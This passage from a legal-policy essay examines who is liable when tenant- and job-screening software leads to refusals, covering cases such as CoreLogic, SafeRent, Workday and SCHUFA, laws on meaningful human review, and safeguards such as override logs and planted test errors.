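The lawyers compared a clean screening report to home insurance. A federal appeals court held in 1992 that an insurer can make housing unavailable by refusing to cover someone, because lenders won't give a mortgage on an uninsured house. The insurer can be liable even though the lender could drop that requirement. The lawyers reasoned that a bad screening report can also make housing unavailable if landlords require a clean one.

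The comparison to an insurer fits a score better than it fits CrimSAFE. An insurer decides whom to insure, much as SafeRent decided which facts would lower a score. With CrimSAFE, the customer chose how many years a theft charge would count.

But CoreLogic had made choices that its customers could not undo. The government's lawyers cited an earlier finding by the trial judge that CrimSAFE put certain traffic accidents in the same category as vandalism. A landlord who wanted to refuse vandals therefore also had to refuse people who had been in those accidents, although CoreLogic conceded that the accidents were irrelevant to whether someone would be a suitable tenant. The Second Circuit acknowledged that CoreLogic had designed the categories but gave more weight to what the customer controlled.

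The U.S. Department of Justice wanted the trial judge to examine how CrimSAFE worked in practice. The judge could consider how often the landlord departed from its results, how other landlords used them and how CoreLogic advertised the product. This would have tested who actually made the decisions as well as who had the formal authority to make them. However, the court papers contain little reliable evidence of how often staff made exceptions.

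The appeals court agreed with the government that the Act does not exclude any type of defendant. It did not send the case back for this closer look, because it thought the trial judge's findings already showed that the connection was too remote.

### Workday as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley's lawsuit relies on a different theory, that the vendor acts for the employer. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications, and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in federal court in California in 2023, claiming that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

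Federal employment discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be an agent if employers had delegated a traditional part of hiring to it, such as rejecting candidates or recommending who should advance. The complaint alleged that Workday's software did more than mechanically apply criteria that employers had written. Lin contrasted the software with office tools such as spreadsheets, which have no such role in choosing candidates.

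She reasoned in part that an employer could not escape the law by paying a recruiting firm to reject applicants, and she saw no good reason to treat software differently. She rejected Mobley's alternative claim that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not alleged that it found workers for employers.

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward as a collective action, which people aged 40 and over can join if they have applied for jobs through Workday since September 2020 and been denied an employment recommendation. Workday objected that its customers used the software in different ways. Lin thought the applicants shared a more basic question, which was whether Workday's recommendation system had a disparate impact on older people. In July 2025 she ruled that the group also included people whose applications went through HiredScore, a product Workday acquired.

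Under the group's definition, the common injury is the missing recommendation, regardless of which employer made the final decision. But Lin did not find in any of these rulings that Workday's tools discriminate. Workday denies that they do and says its customers make the hiring decisions. Lin can break up the group if the evidence shows that the applicants' situations were too different.

Mobley's theory does not transfer easily to renting. The Fair Housing Act does not define "employer," so a vendor cannot qualify as one under that law, and CoreLogic's contract with WinnResidential stated that CoreLogic was not its agent. A contract does not always settle whether a company is an agent, because courts also consider what the company did. The theory does help applicants, since treating the vendor as an agent normally leaves the employer liable too.

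### When a score is a decision in Europe

The EU's Court of Justice came closest to saying that recommending is deciding. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (C-634/21), a bank in Germany refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit information company. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

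Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects, which also carry a right to an explanation. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them or the person has explicitly consented. SCHUFA argued that the article did not apply to it because it only calculated a probability and did not make a decision.

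The court disagreed in December 2023. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. On those facts, SCHUFA's calculation significantly affected the applicant before anyone at the bank acted.

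The judges wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Carmen Arroyo faced a similar gap between WinnResidential and CoreLogic.

The ruling can make SCHUFA responsible under Article 22 without releasing the bank from its own duties toward the applicant. The ruling is also hard for a scoring company to apply, because whether its score counts as a decision depends on how its customers use it. The company may not know whether a lender's staff read the whole file or just checked the score.

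### One refusal under four tests

A woman applies for an apartment. A screening company's model gives her a score of 580, the threshold is 600, and she is refused. The table shows how each ruling would probably treat the screening company, depending on who set the threshold and whether someone with the power to accept her read her file. It applies Lin's test as if she had been rejected for a job, and SCHUFA's as if she had been refused in Europe. It also assumes that she can prove the other parts of her case.

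| Threshold and review | *Louis v. SafeRent* | Second Circuit | *Mobley v. Workday* | SCHUFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord set it, someone read the file | Possible, but harder to prove | Not liable | Probably not an agent | Probably not the company's decision |
| Landlord set it, nobody read the file | Claim can proceed | Probably not liable | Possibly an agent | The company's decision |
| Vendor set it, someone read the file | Possible | Probably not liable | Possibly an agent | Probably not the company's decision |
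| Vendor set it, nobody read the file | Strongest claim | Unsettled | Probably an agent | The company's decision |

The second row roughly describes what happened to Mary Louis. Kelley let her claim proceed even though Metropolitan had set the threshold, because SafeRent alone controlled how her score was calculated. The Second Circuit might well have counted the threshold, and the power to ignore it, as choices that came between the score and the refusal.

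Reading the file makes the most difference under SCHUFA. If a manager studies the woman's application and refuses her because of a recent eviction for damage, the score may have played little part. But if the manager looks at the file and always follows the score anyway, the score is still decisive, so a record that someone opened the file would not be enough to show that the score was unimportant.

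The outcome in the bottom row is the hardest to predict under the Second Circuit's approach, because the vendor has chosen both the model and the threshold, and nobody at the building has considered the applicant. Her lawyers could argue that the landlord was in fact a conduit in this case. The vendor could reply that the landlord chose to buy the product, left the default in place and remained free to accept her.

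The landlord can still be liable in every row because it refused the applicant, and the Fair Housing Act applies to refusals whether they follow from a manager's opinion, a threshold or an unread message. An employer that rejects a candidate on Workday's recommendation can generally be liable too. These cases determine whether the applicant can also hold the vendor responsible, which matters most when the flaw is in a model the landlord cannot inspect or change.

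One can reasonably argue that only the landlord should be liable, because the landlord knows whether the apartment is subsidized, can hear an applicant's explanation and can approve the application. A vendor facing lawsuits over every customer's settings might raise its prices or stop selling useful information. But if only landlords are liable, an applicant who wins a case against one may leave the same model in use at hundreds of other buildings. The SafeRent settlement changed the product, which a judgment against Metropolitan alone would not have done.

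### Federal guidance and rules since 2025

Federal agencies supported the applicants while both housing cases were pending. In January 2023 the government told the Massachusetts court that the Fair Housing Act applies to companies that screen tenants, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*. HUD took the same view in its 2024 guidance on tenant screening, which advised landlords and vendors how to avoid unlawful criteria.

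HUD appears to have formally withdrawn that guidance in September 2025, along with other fair housing guidance, after first taking it off its website. Landlords therefore lack current federal advice on matters such as letting applicants challenge a result or checking whether a screening model suits people with vouchers. The withdrawal did not change what the Act prohibits, and the guidance had never bound courts.

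HUD's disparate-impact regulation has more legal weight. It requires the plaintiff to prove a discriminatory effect, then the defendant to prove a legitimate interest, then the plaintiff to prove a less discriminatory alternative. In January 2026 HUD proposed to remove the regulation and let the courts decide who must prove what, but the Second Circuit was still applying it a month later.

Repealing the regulation would not abolish disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court based its 2015 decision on the Act itself. Courts would have to work out the order of proof from earlier cases, and they might do so differently in different parts of the country. Disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act are less secure now that the CFPB has changed Regulation B, because the Supreme Court has never held that the lending law allows them.

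Federal agencies are less willing to bring these cases, so applicants have to rely more on their own lawsuits and on state law. Massachusetts recognizes disparate-impact claims in housing under its own statute, and its ban on aiding discrimination can apply to a screening company without proof that the company made the decision.

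## Laws that require a human decision

Judges in the SafeRent and CoreLogic cases had to apply a 1968 statute, which predates screening software, to work out who was responsible for a refusal. Several newer laws define what a person must do for a decision to count as human.

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London councils' technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that human review can determine whether rules on automated decisions apply at all. Where the rules do apply, they can require a company to provide human review. A landlord who adds a person to the process may therefore be trying to comply with the rules or to avoid being covered by them.

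### How four jurisdictions define human involvement

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. According to National Law Review, technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to decide "without human involvement". A person's involvement counts only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision, according to Thompson Coburn's *California's ADMT Rules Under the CCPA*. An agent who confirms "decline" without being able to open the file does not meet these conditions.

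Businesses must comply with the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decisions from January 1, 2027. People can then opt out of an automated decision unless the business lets them appeal to a human reviewer. DLA Piper (2026) compares this with Colorado's approach. The agency told commenters that the regulations apply to any technology that uses personal information and computation to replace human decisions, so the software does not have to be AI. That description would fit a lookup table like CrimSAFE's.

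California's test may still do little for renters. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that many systems fall outside it because the underlying privacy act covers only certain businesses. A landlord with four apartments is unlikely to be covered. The act also exempts much of what landlords and screening companies do with consumer reports, because federal credit-reporting law already regulates it.

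The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. If such a decision significantly affects someone, that person can learn about it, respond to it, contest it and have a human intervene. These rules took effect on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they replaced a general ban on such decisions with permission subject to safeguards.

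Parliament did not define "meaningful", but it let ministers specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful. It set a much weaker standard for the intelligence services, whose decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" them. If staff had a day to cancel a refusal email before it was sent, the process would include such an opportunity, even if nobody ever looked at the queued emails.

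The EU still has the older rule, Article 22, which was the basis for the SCHUFA ruling. Courts there have refused to count token human involvement as a human decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court considered Uber's dismissal of drivers its software had flagged for fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but it had not shown what those employees knew or were qualified to judge, and the court called their role little more than symbolic. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. A separate law has since delayed parts of the EU's AI Act.

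Article 14 of the AI Act mainly governs design. It requires vendors to build high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them, which includes being able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output and being aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Another article requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. EU bodies agreed in May 2026 to delay the Act, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the high-risk duties now start on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but not tenant screening as such, so a product that only matched criminal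 records might not count as high-risk.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when software's output was a "non-de minimis factor" that affected the outcome. Having a person review every output does not exempt a company, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026). After a refusal, the applicant can ask for review by a person with authority to "approve, modify, or override" the decision. That person must have training, consider the available primary evidence, know the main factors behind the output, and "not default" to it.

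| Law | Operative words | If a person is really involved | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy regulations | "without human involvement" | The rules on automated decisions do not apply | January 1, 2027 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | "no meaningful human involvement" | The safeguards for automated decisions do not apply | February 5, 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | "non-de minimis factor" | The law applies anyway if the output affected the outcome | January 1, 2027, with enforcement on hold |
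| EU AI Act, Article 14 | "effectively overseen" | The vendor's duties stay the same | December 2, 2027 for most listed uses |

In California and the UK, a company has fewer duties if a person is really involved in the decision. This encourages companies to give staff a real say, but also to claim that an employee who only clicked a button had one. Colorado's law gives companies less reason to make that claim.

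### Who has to prove it in Colorado

Colorado adopted rules on November 19, 2026 that put much of the burden of proof on the company. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that the rules presume a software-generated score, classification or recommendation about a person influenced the decision if the company reviewed it before or while deciding. Staney writes about recruiters, but the law also covers residential leases. A bare "Record(s) Found" message sorts applicants into two classes, so the presumption makes it harder for a landlord to argue that the message was too slight to matter.

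A company can rebut the presumption. Under an October draft of the rules, summarized in Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), relevant evidence included whether the decision-maker had independently analyzed substantial primary evidence and whether the company's materials told staff to treat the output as authoritative. Metropolitan's letter to Mary Louis, which said the company could not override the screening result, would have been damaging evidence under that draft.

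The right to a review is weaker than the definition of one. Companies have to provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", though a company that declines must give specific evidence that it would not be, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The October draft presumed that review was reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as shelter. A landlord would probably argue that refusing an applicant one apartment is not irreversible, since she can apply for another.

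The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and the equivalent of 0.4 of a full-time employee to implement the law in its first year. The AI company xAI sued to block the law, and a court order bars the attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's motion, as Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explained in late November. xAI had 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file that motion.

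Critics disagree about whether the law goes too far. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that many industries are exempt and that people cannot sue over violations. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, warned that the low threshold could disrupt routine business. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained that the state had not estimated what compliance would cost. That complaint seems fair, since whether a company has to offer a review depends partly on what the review costs.

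### Decisions reserved for people

Some laws require a particular kind of person to make a decision, whatever the degree of human involvement would otherwise be. Since January 2025, California has allowed health insurers to deny, delay or modify care as medically unnecessary only if a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, makes the decision. Software may assist, and the law doesn't prohibit insurers from approving claims automatically.

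This law specifies what qualifications the person deciding must have, but not how long she must spend on each decision. Cigna's 1.2-second PXDX denials already carried a doctor's signature. A regulator would have to show that the doctor had not really decided, and the insurer would first point to her signature as evidence that she had.

In September 2026 California also adopted a law against firing workers by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on the subject, the "No Robo Bosses Act", in October 2025. The word "alone" weakens any such ban, because an employer can have a manager sign the dismissal.

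A housing rule could copy the insurance law's one-sided design by letting software accept applicants but requiring a person to make any refusal. At WinnResidential in 2018, a person would have had to read 762 files on criminal records out of roughly 35,000.

### An executive who answers without deciding

British financial regulation makes a named person responsible but doesn't require her to decide individual cases. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which started with banks in 2016 and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019, regulators approve each senior manager, and the firm must file a statement of her responsibilities. When the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can penalize her only if it proves that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

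Buying from a vendor does not end that responsibility. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its IT supplier properly.

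If landlords had a similar regime, an executive at WinnResidential would have accepted responsibility in writing for the CrimSAFE settings before anyone screened Mikhail Arroyo. An investigator could have found her name in a day, instead of learning how the company made its choices from trial testimony. This approach suits the view that authority stays with the firm that chose the settings. It would not have ensured that the same person knew about both Arroyo's injury and his charge, because a senior manager can take every reasonable step in overseeing a rule and never hear about an applicant it doesn't suit.

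### Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks many of these laws make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that restrict fully automated decisions or require people to oversee algorithms. Green argues that the policies wrongly assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, because research mostly shows that people defer to bad advice and often override good advice for bad reasons.

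If he is right, a requirement for human oversight fails to help and also does harm. It lets an agency adopt a tool it could not defend on its merits, because officials can say that a person makes the final decision. When the tool fails, blame shifts from the vendor and the officials who chose the tool to the employee who should have noticed. This happened to some extent in the CoreLogic trial, where an instruction that the site manager could not follow counted in the vendor's favor.

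Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and the agency could not go ahead without approval.

One objection to Green is that he generalizes too far about what people can do. The child-abuse hotline staff in Allegheny County tended to reject wrong scores, and they had their own information and some power to disagree. Green could answer that most workplaces lack those conditions, and many leasing offices do. But that is a reason to require the conditions, as California and Colorado partly do, rather than to reject oversight that has them.

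Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price suggest another reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They point out that a person in an automated system may be there to explain the result, slow the process down, or treat the applicant with respect, as well as to correct errors. Carmen Arroyo needed someone who could hear a fact that was not in any database. A reviewer could have done that even if they predicted crime no better than CrimSAFE.

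Green's remedy is also hard to apply to private landlords, who don't need anyone's approval to buy software. If the law didn't require human review, they may just use the same software without it.

Legislators can partly address the objection about blame through the way they write liability rules. In discrimination suits under Colorado law, SB 26-189 requires courts to divide fault between the vendor and the company that used the product. It also voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, and it bars either from using the software as a defense.

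Green's worry still applies to one of the exceptions, though. The vendor is not liable for uses it did not intend, document, market or contract for. A vendor whose manual tells staff to verify every record could argue that a landlord who skipped this step had misused the product. The landlord could respond by citing the sales brochure, if it promised an automatic decision as CoreLogic's did.

### Five questions about one decision

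Together, the definitions suggest testing an individual refusal by asking whether a named person had the facts of the case, the competence and enough time to weigh them, the power to depart from the recommendation, and a duty to give reasons.

California's and Colorado's definitions both cover facts, competence and power. Neither covers time, though Staney expects companies in Colorado to need evidence of how much time the decision-maker had. The requirements for giving reasons are the least developed. A company in Colorado must describe the decision and the software's role in it, but the October draft dropped a separate requirement to disclose the "principal reasons".

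The table applies the test to a leasing agent who sees only "decline" and to a reviewer at the same company who has the whole file.

| Question | Leasing agent | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | No. She cannot tell what the record is, or whether it is his | Yes, if the file includes the court record and the applicant's explanation |
| Competence | She may judge people well, but has nothing to judge | Yes, if she can read court records and knows the settings |
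| Time | Makes no difference without the facts | Depends on her workload |
| Power to depart | Often none | Yes, if she can accept the applicant herself and managers tolerate reasonable exceptions |
| Reasons | She can only repeat the message | Yes, if she must write them down |

The agent fails on the first question, and doing well on the others would not make up for it. She would need both the applicant's file and an override button. With only the button, she could accept people at random or because she liked them, and with only the file, she could see a mistake but not correct it.

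The reviewer's answers include many conditions, and the one about time is easy to check. Under the same job description, she could have 40 files in an eight-hour day, which allows 12 minutes for each, or 400, which allows 72 seconds. Seventy-two seconds may be enough to notice a wrong middle name but not to call a court.

Passing the test does not mean that she used her judgment. She may have everything she needs and still click through the files because she wants to go home. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sarah Sterz and colleagues, 2024) has a similar list of conditions that includes "fitting intentions", meaning that the overseer wants to do the job. A statute cannot make her want to do it, but an employer can check for signs that she doesn't.

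If a refusal fails the test, the landlord cannot truthfully claim that the agent considered the applicant. The refusal may still be legal and justified. An applicant with three recent court-ordered evictions might be refused under any procedure.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

**Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing.** Requiring a reviewer to explain her refusals as well as her exceptions makes her accountable for being right, not only for disagreeing with the software. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested a version of this idea in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who expected to justify their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer errors from relying on the aid. The students were not professionals and had no boss, but the experiment suggests that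 it matters what people must account for.

Staff could also record their own view before they see the recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people use an AI's suggestions to cut carbohydrates from meals. Designs that made people think first, for instance by having them choose before the suggestion appeared, reduced reliance on bad suggestions more than explanations did. People liked these designs least, so staff will probably complain about them.

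**A signed record of who chose the settings** would give the date, the executive's name and the reason for each lookback period or threshold. There seems to be no direct test of whether signing changes what executives choose. The nearest evidence is the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation of the senior managers regime, in which most firms surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behavior, but firms have an incentive to give their regulator that answer. The case for a signed record rests more on its usefulness afterwards and on the little time it takes, a few minutes per setting.

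**Override logs.** Colorado requires companies to keep, for at least three years, the records needed to show compliance. The statute suggests keeping software version numbers and change logs, but it does not mention overrides. A log of overrides would show which settings staff disagree with most and who receives exceptions. It would miss disagreements staff kept to themselves, so an employer would also have to reread a random sample of unchallenged refusals.

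**Planted errors.** An employer can add invented files with a known mistake, such as a record belonging to someone with a different birth date, and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports similarly project images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. This helps because people tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search images for tools. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who rarely sees a wrong "decline" may similarly stop looking for one, although reading files is a different task from scanning images.

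A small test gives only a rough estimate of one reviewer's accuracy. If she catches seven of ten planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. The employer would need many more files to rank its staff, but it could pool the results to find out whether reviewers as a group catch most errors. It would also have to keep the invented applicants out of its real records and make sure that testing did not delay real applicants.

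### Delay and unequal treatment

The October draft of Colorado's rules gave companies 45 days to complete a review. Holding a $1,500-a-month apartment empty for 45 days would cost the landlord $2,250 in rent. Few landlords would do it, so many successful reviews would come after the apartment had been rented to someone else. A two-day hold would cost $100 and allow time for a 12-minute review if the reviewer were available. A fast review would therefore help a renter more than most of the procedural detail in these laws, and a landlord who reviewed the file before refusing would not need to reopen the decision.

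More discretion also means less consistency. If one reviewer accepts 70% of applicants with a certain kind of dropped charge and another accepts 40%, an applicant's chances depend on which reviewer handles the application. If the difference follows race or nationality, as it did for some of the professionals who overrode the "fair" AI in the European study, the landlord creates the legal risk it bought the software to avoid.

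An employer can measure this by giving both reviewers some of the same files, which doubles the work on those files. If both excuse nearly every dropped charge, executives can change the setting, which gives the reviewers more time for cases that no setting can cover.

Some landlords will look for a cheaper way to comply. Colorado's law excludes tools that only organize or present information for a person to review, so a landlord could switch to a report with no score or recommendation. Staff would then have to read about 8,000 files a year instead of 762, based on WinnResidential's 2018 volume and CoreLogic's figure of 23% with some criminal record. At five minutes each, that is about 670 hours instead of 64. The switch would also let staff turn down several thousand people whom the filter had not flagged.
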